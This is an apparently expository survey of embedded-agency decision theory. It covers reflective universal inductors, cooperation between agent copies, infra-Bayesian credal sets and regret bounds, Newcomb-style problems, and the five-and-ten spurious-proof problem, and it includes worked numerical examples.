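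Suppose all the robots in a warehouse run the same software, which is equally likely to be version A or version B. At a certain junction, version A turns left 90% of the time and version B 30%. Before acting, a robot expects another robot to turn left with probability 0.6. If the first robot then turns left, the probability that they all run version A rises to 0.75, and so does the probability that the other robot turns left. Self-AIXI would still assign 0.6 to the other robot turning left, because its own actions change only its beliefs about its own policy.

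An embedded Bayesian agent chooses an action by comparing the futures it would predict after observing itself take each one. It must give every action a nonzero probability, because a forecast conditioned on an event with probability zero is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a *grain of uncertainty*. An agent that knows its own program completely can reach a contradiction when it asks what would happen if it acted differently, which is a central difficulty for proof-based choice. An embedded Bayesian agent is unsure which policy it is running, so a different action is unexpected but not contradictory.

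If the agent has a grain of truth about its universe, the convergence theorem covers its own actions as well as its percepts. This condition is harder for the agent to meet than for a passive observer. The agent is part of the universe it has to predict, so changing its prior or planning method also changes that universe.

### A predictor used inside its own hypotheses

A reflective oracle gives one class of universes that contains these agents, and Meulemans and colleagues construct another with a *reflective universal inductor*. The inductor is a mixture $\rho$ of universes, with more weight on the simpler ones. Programs in these universes can consult an oracle that answers questions of the form

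$$\text{Is } \rho(b \mid h) > p\,?$$

where $b$ is a possible next digit, $h$ is the sequence so far and $p$ is a fraction. The oracle's answers therefore depend on programs that use those answers. As with a reflective oracle, the answer can be random when the two sides are equal, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists. They do not know whether there is only one.

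Agents that predict with $\rho$ can now appear in the universes that $\rho$ averages over. They can predict one another without simulating one another, because the oracle's answers already account for their mutual predictions.

Like Solomonoff's mixture, the inductor leaves out the probability that a program never produces an output, whereas a reflective oracle divides that probability up. But all agents that use the inductor must share a prior, and each program must set how many queries it can make before each output digit. Ten queries are enough to find a probability to within about 0.001. Planning exactly over an endless future, however, could take infinitely many queries, so the agents have to approximate. If they look further ahead and reduce their errors over time, their choices still approach the best response to their beliefs.

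The inductor is incomputable, so a real agent could only approximate it. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lose the grain of truth, and they leave open how much this would harm the agent's predictions.

### Why simplicity links an agent to its copies

A prior that favours short programs also favours universes whose agents resemble one another. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe one agent's program. Describing two agents with unrelated programs of this length takes about 200 bits. If the second agent is a copy of the first, we can describe the program once and add an instruction to use it twice. If that instruction takes 5 bits, the total is 105 bits.

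Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by the *degree of functional similarity* between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$:

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Here $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the prior weight of the universe in which $\pi$ and $\nu$ occur together, and $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$ are their separate weights. In the example, the environment consists of the other agent, so $S$ is about 200 − 105 = 95 bits. The upper limit on total prediction loss is also 95 bits lower for an agent with connected beliefs than for one that multiplies the separate weights, although each agent's actual loss may be below its limit.

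They prove that the simplicity prior always makes such connections, whatever programming language we use to measure program length. For any number of bits, some policy and environment have a degree of similarity greater than that number. The proof uses specially constructed programs with a shared part, but the same argument applies to many programs built from common subroutines.

An agent should not necessarily expect to meet its copy, because the 95 bits are only the difference in description length between a universe with a copy and one with an unrelated agent that happens to have the same program. If the opponent has a different program that takes only 3 bits to describe, the universe takes about 103 bits, which is less than the 105 for a copy. The total weight of copies depends on all the alternatives and on the programming language.

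### Playing against a possible copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player receives 0. An agent believes with probability $c$ that its opponent is an exact copy, which will make the same choice. Otherwise, the opponent's choice is independent, and it cooperates with probability $q$. The agent's expected rewards are

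$$\text{cooperate: } 2c + 2(1-c)q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-c)q$$

Cooperating is worth $2c - 1$ more than defecting, so the agent should cooperate if $c$ is above 1/2. For example, if $c$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2.

The players can also learn whether they are copies. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy. They always make the same choice because they have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way. Each match gives them evidence that they are copies.

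The strength of this evidence depends on how surprising the match would be between unrelated players. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that an unrelated player would defect in the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who also defects. After $k$ rounds in which both defect, the probability that the opponent is a copy is

$$c_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, and $m_k$ falls as in the table.

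| Rounds of defection so far | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | +0.11 |

Both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth round onwards. But suppose 30% of the prior weight belonged to players who always defect against a defector. Then $m_k$ would never fall below 0.3, the probability of a copy would never exceed 0.45, and the same two agents would defect forever. With that prior, they would learn to cooperate only if $\alpha$ were above 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23.

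### The causal objection

*Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. Its defenders argue that the agent's choice has no effect on its copy, since the two choose at the same time and can't communicate. Defecting gets the agent 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. They conclude that the agent should defect even if it is certain that its opponent is a copy. They accept that cooperating would be evidence that the copy will cooperate too, but they don't count that as a reason to cooperate.

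Embedded Bayesian agents follow *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that the agent would most like to learn it had taken. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the causal calculation, which treats the agent's choice as an outside intervention, is correct for an agent outside the system it is modelling. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe and follows the same laws as everything else. If the agent treats its choice as an outside intervention, it throws away evidence, makes worse predictions and gets 1 point instead of 2.

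This reply is convincing about prediction, since an agent that knows it has an exact copy should expect their choices to match. But a causal decision theorist can accept that forecast and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate. The two theories differ on whether an agent should compare actions by what they reveal or by what they cause, and the convergence theorems don't settle that.

An agent with separate beliefs can also learn to cooperate if it considers an environment in which the opponent's move echoes its own. If the echo gets the same prior weight as a copy, the agent switches to cooperation by the same rule. It cooperates because it wrongly believes that its choice causes the opponent's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity justifies giving substantial weight to a copy, but that such weight is harder to justify for the echo.

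### Equilibria with connected beliefs

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including how its actions are connected with those of others. Those beliefs must also match what happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in repeated games where all actions are visible, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium.

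Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one example. Suppose each agent assigns a probability of 0.999 to both agents cooperating and 0.001 to both defecting. Each then expects the other to defect if it defects, so it cooperates. The probability of defection can shrink to zero without changing this expectation. In the limit, both agents are certain that they will cooperate, and they do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player assumes that the other's strategy would stay the same if it changed its own, so both defect.

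These agents may never test their beliefs about actions they don't take, just as the two Bayesians in matching pennies never left their routines. Meulemans and colleagues show that in environments where agents also have to learn the rewards, any deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. Connected beliefs can make the problem worse, since an agent may treat leaving its routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

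A stricter concept, the *embedded equilibrium*, requires the agents to agree on how their policies are connected. They share a probability distribution over the universes that could result if one of them acted differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if this distribution includes only universes in which the agents' choices match, but mutual defection is the only equilibrium if it treats their choices as independent. In a repeated game with visible actions, agents that start with identical beliefs approach an embedded equilibrium, but those beliefs affect which one they reach.

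### How large is a model that includes the agent?

Including the agent in a model can greatly reduce the memory the model requires. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions, and an agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts only the histories that this agent and this environment actually produce together. The size of each model is the smallest number of states it needs. Two histories share a state if they lead to the same predictions.

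In one example, the environment contains a hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent receives a reading of the bit that is correct, say, 80% of the time. Each reading of 1 then multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by four, and each reading of 0 divides them by four. If the agent can leave the bit unchanged indefinitely, the odds can be any power of four, so the environment model needs infinitely many states.

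Suppose a controller always resets the bit after leaving it unchanged once or twice. It gets at most three readings of the same bit, so the odds have only seven possible values, from $4^{-3}$ to $4^3$. The controller has three memory states. The agent model and the joint model are finite, although the environment model is infinite.

The joint model is sometimes larger than a model of the environment alone. A model of the echo environment needs only one state, because each percept depends only on the latest action. But if the agent repeats the actions 0, 0, 1, the joint model needs three states to track the agent's place in the cycle.

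Baltieri and colleagues also prove that if an environment model covers only the actions the agent might actually take, we can always obtain its states by merging states of the joint model, apart from one extra state for impossible histories. The restricted model therefore has at most one more state than the joint model.

A joint model can save a bounded agent a lot of memory, but it lacks some of the predictions the agent needs for planning. The controller's joint model does not predict what would happen if the controller left the bit unchanged ten times in a row, so the controller can't use the model to find out whether that would be a better policy.

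## How can an agent learn when none of its hypotheses is true?

Reflective oracles let ideal agents consider true hypotheses about worlds that contain those agents, but no real machine has such an oracle. A bounded embedded agent usually can't represent a complete, true description of its world. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), gives the agent incomplete hypotheses. Each one describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open, so it can be true even if the agent can never model the whole world.

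### Confident and wrong

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) describes a Bayesian who assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the Bayesian's probability of heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, every hypothesis is false, but the forecast settles harmlessly near 1/2.

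Suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After the first flip, the Bayesian gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next two flips are tails. After seven flips, five of them heads, it gives heads 2/3 again, and the next eight flips are tails. At the end of every run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run.

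More data makes the Bayesian more certain but no more accurate. After about a million flips, it is almost sure that the coin favours one side by two to one. After two million, it is just as sure that the coin favours the other side. Before each flip, a bookmaker who knew the pattern could sell the Bayesian a ticket that pays one dollar if the coin lands on the side that the bookmaker knows won't come up. The Bayesian would consider the price fair, and the bookmaker would gain about 46 cents per flip indefinitely.

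An opponent who can predict the learner can do similar damage. Another of Gelb's examples uses two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The opponent chooses which question to ask, pays $1.10 for a correct answer and collects $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who thinks its answers have no connection with the choice of question expects to gain 5 cents per round. But the opponent knows the answers and can predict the Bayesian's replies, so it asks a question the Bayesian will get wrong if either question allows this. The Bayesian would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so it loses an average of 47.5 cents per round (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1).

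### The learning-theoretic agenda

Infra-Bayesianism is part of a larger programme that Kosoy sets out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and starts by listing what AIXI lacks. For example, AIXI does well on average over many possible universes, but we live in only one, so Kosoy wants separate guarantees for each possible environment. Kosoy proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. A regret bound then shows which facts an agent can learn and how quickly.

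Useful bounds of this kind are impossible in some environments, such as those with traps or those that give a reward only after the agent enters a secret password. A password of 20 binary digits takes only 20 bits to describe, but an agent that has to guess it needs about half a million attempts on average. A regret bound that covers such environments must therefore grow steeply with the length of the environment's description.

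The third obstacle is that the true environment may not be in the hypothesis class. In an AXRP interview (2021), Kosoy connects this with embedded agency, because an agent that reasons about improving itself can't have a perfect model of itself. A common response is *agnostic learning*, which makes no assumption about the environment and tries only to match the best strategy in some chosen class. Kosoy and Pathak note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) that this usually takes an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning. Infra-Bayesianism instead keeps the assumption that some hypothesis is true, but makes it much easier to satisfy.

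### Hypotheses that leave things open

A warehouse robot might hypothesize that the loading door opens at nine every morning, without predicting what the forklift drivers will do. An infra-Bayesian represents this hypothesis as a credal set containing every probability distribution in which the door always opens at nine. A credal set is closed, so it includes the limits of its members, and convex, so it includes every mixture of them.

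The agent has no probabilities for which member of the set is correct. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight. The agent values a plan by its expected reward under the worst member of the credal set $\Psi$:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

Here $f$ is the reward from the plan in each possible outcome. The agent chooses the plan for which this minimum is highest.

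Suppose the agent wins 1 point for guessing a coin toss correctly, and knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. If it bets on heads, the worst case is a 0.3 chance of heads, so it can count on only 0.3 points in expectation. If it bets on tails, the worst case is a 0.7 chance of heads, and it can again count on only 0.3. But if it tosses a fair coin of its own to decide, its chance of winning is

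$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$$

whatever the chance of heads $p$ is. The guarantee requires that nothing can adjust $p$ after seeing the agent's own toss. Otherwise $p$ could be 0.3 whenever the agent bets on heads and 0.7 whenever it bets on tails, and the guarantee would fall back to 0.3.

In the question game, the credal set includes every way the opponent might choose the questions. Any fixed pair of answers has a worst case of −47.5 cents, so the infra-Bayesian refuses to bet and loses nothing. If it had a coin that the opponent couldn't predict, it could answer at random and expect to gain 5 cents.

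Credal sets also let an agent use a small model in place of a large one. Gelb's introductory series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, describes how to merge the states of a detailed model into coarser ones. The robot might use a single state, "aisle 3 is busy", for millions of arrangements of pallets. If its chance of getting through in time is between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the arrangement, the small model stores only that range. Any reward guaranteed in the small model is also guaranteed in the full warehouse.

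### Keeping to a plan after an observation

If an agent learns from an observation in the obvious way, by updating every distribution in its credal set using Bayes' rule, it may abandon a plan that it had good reason to make.

Suppose a pallet is in bay 1 or bay 2, and a robot has no idea which. A fair coin decides who gets to look for it. On tails, a colleague searches bay 1, and the robot gets 1 point if the pallet is there. On heads, the robot can either search bay 2 and get 1 point if the pallet is there, or take a guaranteed 0.4 points. The expected rewards before the toss are as follows.

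| Plan for heads | Pallet in bay 1 | Pallet in bay 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search bay 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the sure reward | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The robot plans to search, because the two searches together cover both bays. Then the coin lands heads. If the robot updates each distribution separately, it no longer counts the tails branch. Searching bay 2 now has a worst case of 0, so the robot takes the guaranteed 0.4 instead.

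The infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of what the other branch was worth. Each member of the agent's belief is now a probability distribution $\mu$ with a scale $\lambda$ and an added constant $b$, and its value for a plan is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

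$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

where $L$ is 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and $g$ is the reward. The first part keeps only the branch that occurred. The second adds the expected reward from the branches that did not.

After heads, the member with the pallet in bay 1 has a constant of 0.5, because tails had probability 1/2 and would have earned 1 point. The member with the pallet in bay 2 has a constant of 0. Searching is worth 0 + 0.5 under the first member and 0.5 + 0 under the second, while the sure reward is worth 0.2 + 0.5 under the first and 0.2 + 0 under the second. The worst case is again 0.5 for searching and 0.2 for the sure reward, so the robot keeps to its plan. A final rescaling returns the values to a standard scale without changing their order.

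If the belief has only one member, the constant is the same for every plan and makes no difference, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the agent's beliefs after an observation depend partly on its goals, because the constants contain rewards.

### What infra-Bayesians can learn

An infra-Bayesian learner starts with a class of credal-set hypotheses and has to find out which of them it can rely on. The simplest setting is a *bandit*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees what follows. In each round, nature may choose any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and may take the whole history into account. Regret compares the agent's total reward over $T$ rounds with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis $h^*$:

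$$R_T = T \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that an agent can limit its expected regret over $T$ rounds to roughly the order of $\sqrt{T}$ when its hypotheses are linear constraints of a certain kind. The agent has to know $T$ in advance.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) improves this bound and gives a test for which hypothesis classes an agent can learn. A class counts as learnable if regret grows no faster than $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1. The test considers hypotheses that would be hard to tell apart from the agent's current forecast, and measures how much reward the agent could lose if one of them were true, even if it chose its actions as well as possible. If this loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of the permitted difference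 from the forecast, and the agent has a good enough forecasting method, the class is learnable. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can learn the class.

For a finite class with finitely many observations, Appel and Kosoy construct the forecasts with a prediction market, partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts fall outside its credal set. The total money is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and the forecasts therefore can't keep falling outside the true hypothesis's credal set.

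This isn't enough on its own. If the true hypothesis is only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, forecasts of 0.9 are consistent with it, even if the reward is always 0.8. The market therefore has one more bettor, a pessimist who profits whenever the forecasts are higher than the rewards received.

Appel and Kosoy also apply their theory to worlds with several states, where each action leads to a next state that nature picks from a credal set. The agent plays many episodes of fixed length, so it can't be trapped for longer than one episode. With suitably bounded rewards, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew as the two-thirds power. For a million episodes, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000, although the bounds also depend on the number of states. The algorithm that achieves the new bound is not efficient to run.

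### The cost of finding the worst case

Kosoy and Pathak give the first learner of this kind that is efficient in both data and computing time. In their setting, each arm is a point in one ball, and each outcome is a point in another. For each arm, a hypothesis gives a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, it might fix the total number of parcels that arrive at two doors without fixing how many arrive at each.

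The learner records the average outcomes it has seen as an ellipsoid (a stretched ball). It picks the arm with the best worst-case outcome within the ellipsoid and plays it many times. If the average result fits the ellipsoid, the reward was nearly as good as the learner expected. If it doesn't, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically, so the reward seldom falls far below what the learner expected.

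With blocks of fixed length, this method has regret of about $T^{2/3}$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes, improved the bound to about $\sqrt{T}$ by having the method end a block early when the block's results don't match the record. Apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can do better in this setting as $T$ grows.

Kosoy and Pathak also show that small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Finding the best arm is then hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. In another example, finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis is still hard. An efficient infra-Bayesian agent for realistic problems will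 therefore need hypotheses with special structure.

### Worlds that depend on the agent's policy

In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A perfect predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. An agent that takes only the closed box gets $1 million, and an agent that takes both gets $1,000. The closed box's contents depend on the agent's policy, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to actions the agent has already taken.

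An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the prediction unspecified, so that the agent assumes the worst case. But for an agent that takes one box, the worst case would be a mistaken prediction and an empty box, so the hypothesis needs some way to exclude mistaken predictions.

Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (December 2025) solves this by letting the probabilities in a hypothesis add up to less than 1. The missing probability stands for a logical contradiction. If the agent acts against the prediction, the whole branch gets probability zero. Outcomes have losses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the agent minimises its largest expected loss. A contradictory branch adds no loss, so it can't raise this maximum.

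Suppose the loss is 0 for getting $1 million and 1 for getting $1,000. A mistaken prediction is a contradiction, which counts as a loss of 0. A correct prediction gives a loss of 0 if the agent takes one box and 1 if it takes both. The worst-case loss is therefore 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so the agent takes one box. These sets are "fuzzy" because a distribution can belong to one to a degree between 0 and 1.

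Evidential decision theory also takes one box, but Gelb gives two cases where it does worse than an infra-Bayesian agent. In *XOR blackmail*, a house has a 1% chance of termites that would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict what the owner will do, writes to demand $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are termites or the owner will pay, but not both. An evidential reasoner who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. An owner who always pays loses $10,990 on average, while the infra-Bayesian refuses to pay and loses $10,000 on average.

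In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. Causal and evidential reasoners refuse once they see heads. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends, because a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average.

The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are open and the predictor fills the second box only if the agent would take only that box if it saw it full. An agent that would do this should get $1 million. But if the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes, the second box is empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the prediction. The worst case therefore includes this mistake, and the agent learns to expect an empty box.

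Gelb calls the missing condition *pseudocausality*. Roughly, if a policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under that policy, it must do as well as the best one. When this holds, the policies that are best for a patient infra-Bayesian over many repetitions are also best for the original problem.

A small amount of noise can satisfy this condition. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, the agent will sometimes see a full box and contradict the prediction. After 1,000 rounds of the same wrong prediction, the chance that the agent has never contradicted it is only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, so a prediction that is wrong every time is no longer the worst case.

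### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes. When its belief contained only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian, as the theory requires. In Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and up to $10 in the closed one, it took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But the agent already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

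Another experiment had two arms, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent had a fixed prior. The table gives results for agents that always chose the arm that looked best.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
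|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret as the Bayesian had. These experiments show that an agent can run the update and that the update protects against a bad prior. They don't test the setting that motivates the theory, a world too complex for any of the agent's models. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

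### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Aryal and colleagues also tested a bandit in which the first arm's chance of paying off was always between 30% and 70% and the second arm's between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian always chose the second arm, because its minimum chance was higher. It would do this even if the first arm paid off 70% of the time for years and the second only 40%. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive in order to lower its payoff once the agent switches.

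Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds give a better answer. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the class also included the true hypothesis that the first arm has at least a 60% chance of reward in every round, the agent would learn to rely on that hypothesis and earn at least about 0.6 per round on average. How pessimistic the agent is therefore depends on its hypotheses. An agent whose only hypothesis is that anything can happen has no reason to prefer any action.

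Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung proposed minimising worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss. When a commenter on Gelb's account of the fuzzy theory asked how it relates to their work, the reply was that minimising regret combines poorly with learning. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that, in some worlds with several states, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

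Another objection, from a comment on Gelb's essay, is that an agent can sometimes learn a hypothesis that it can't compute. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner can submit a network of 50 points that are all linked, for which the first function returns 50 and the second returns 1. One reply was that the example works but such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe.

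Abram Demski objects that a rational change of belief need not follow a fixed update rule. The infra-Bayesian update needs an observation that rules out some branches, so it doesn't cover changes that come from calculation alone, such as those in a logical inductor's prices. The regret bounds don't depend on that rule, because they concern only the reward an algorithm earns. Appel and Kosoy's market learns by moving money between bettors instead, but it must compute exactly what each hypothesis allows before every forecast, so it doesn't account for logical uncertainty either.

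## How can an agent learn which actions are best when it takes only some of them?

An agent's regret depends on the rewards of actions it didn't take. A video-game player can work out these rewards by imagining other button presses. But an embedded agent's action is itself a fact about the world. If the agent can deduce its action in advance, it may draw absurd conclusions about the actions it won't take.

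### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and wants as much money as possible. A Bayesian agent that is certain it will take the five has no defined forecast for taking the ten. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that uses proofs instead. It knows its own program and that of its universe, which pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent looks for proofs of statements of this form, where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10:

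> If I take the five, I get $x$ dollars, and if I take the ten, I get $y$ dollars.

If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, although we would expect it to take the ten. Let $P$ be the statement with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$.

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
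3. The universe pays 5 dollars, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of $P$ is true too.
5. Therefore, if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, because each step only follows the instructions in the two programs. It therefore proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$".
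6. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove this only for statements it already proves, so $P$ has a proof.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The first five steps show only that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. Step 6 uses Löb's theorem to conclude that such a proof exists. For an agent with a limited search, the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which is why the search has to be long enough.

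Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no error, since the agent does take the five. More thinking doesn't help the agent, and it never sees what the ten would have paid. Checking that a proof is valid doesn't protect the agent either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside and acts on it only if it is valid. A malicious supplier can send this agent a spurious proof, which passes the check.

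### Restricting the proofs

One repair is to try short proofs first and act on the first one that gives the payoffs of both actions. In such a simple universe, the agent takes the ten, because the true payoffs are very easy to prove. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can also be short, and don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If a complicated program pays the same amounts, the proof of the true payoffs may be longer than the spurious one. Stopping the search early has the same weakness, since it helps only if the limit is long enough to include the true proof but too short to include the spurious one.

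Another repair is the *chicken rule*. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. In the simple universe, the system can easily prove that taking the ten earns 10 dollars. If it could also prove that taking the ten earns nothing, it could combine the two into a proof that the agent won't take the ten. The agent would then take the ten, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the agent won't find a spurious proof against the ten. But the agent must search long enough to find proofs of the true payoffs, which a bounded agent in a complicated world can't do.

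### Replacing proofs with prices

An agent that can't prove what its actions earn could estimate it with a logical inductor, whose probabilities are market prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this agent can also take the five forever.

Each day, the agent compares its expected payoff given that it takes the five with its expected payoff given that it takes the ten. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and makes conditional bets, which the market cancels if the condition isn't met. The trader bets that the agent will get 5 dollars if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. These bets set the prices, so the agent takes the five. The first bet is accurate and the market cancels the second, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

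Sam Eisenstat noted in a comment that the agent in this example takes the ten if the prices obey the simple laws of logic each day and every proved statement costs a dollar. But this fix relies on proofs of what each action earns, and the reason for using a logical inductor was to avoid needing such proofs.

We could instead give the agent fixed beliefs about actions it never takes, as in the embedded equilibria of Meulemans and colleagues. The agent can then evaluate every action, but experience never corrects those beliefs.

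### Forcing the agent to explore

An agent that is slightly unsure what it will do can still have unreasonable expectations about its actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because its circuits would then be damaged. If this is its only reason for going left, it is reasoning badly.

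*Epsilon-exploration* makes the agent try every action. If the market gives an action a probability below, say, 1%, the agent takes that action. Garrabrant shows that the agent then takes the ten on all but about 1% of days. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those days as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary days.

Random actions could be ruinous even if the agent takes them only one time in a hundred. A subtler problem is that an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't predict it, but an agent that steals as a policy won't get the job.

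In Garrabrant's version with payoffs, the agent gets the note it takes, plus 100 dollars multiplied by the probability its own market assigned to it taking the five. An agent that takes the five on 99% of days gets about 104 dollars on those days. When it explores by taking the ten, it gets about 109, because the market's probability didn't reflect the exploration. The agent learns that the ten is worth 5 dollars more and switches to it. The market's probability for the five soon drops to match, and the agent's usual payoff falls to about 11 dollars.

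Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns facts the agent already knows. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin before it chooses, but a powerful predictor doesn't. On heads, the agent gets an extra 100 dollars if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five on tails. The best policy is to take the five on tails and the ten on heads, which earns an average of 57.50 dollars. But after tails, the prediction doesn't affect the agent's payoff, and after heads, the agent can't change what it would have done on tails. So it learns to take the ten every time and earns 10 dollars.

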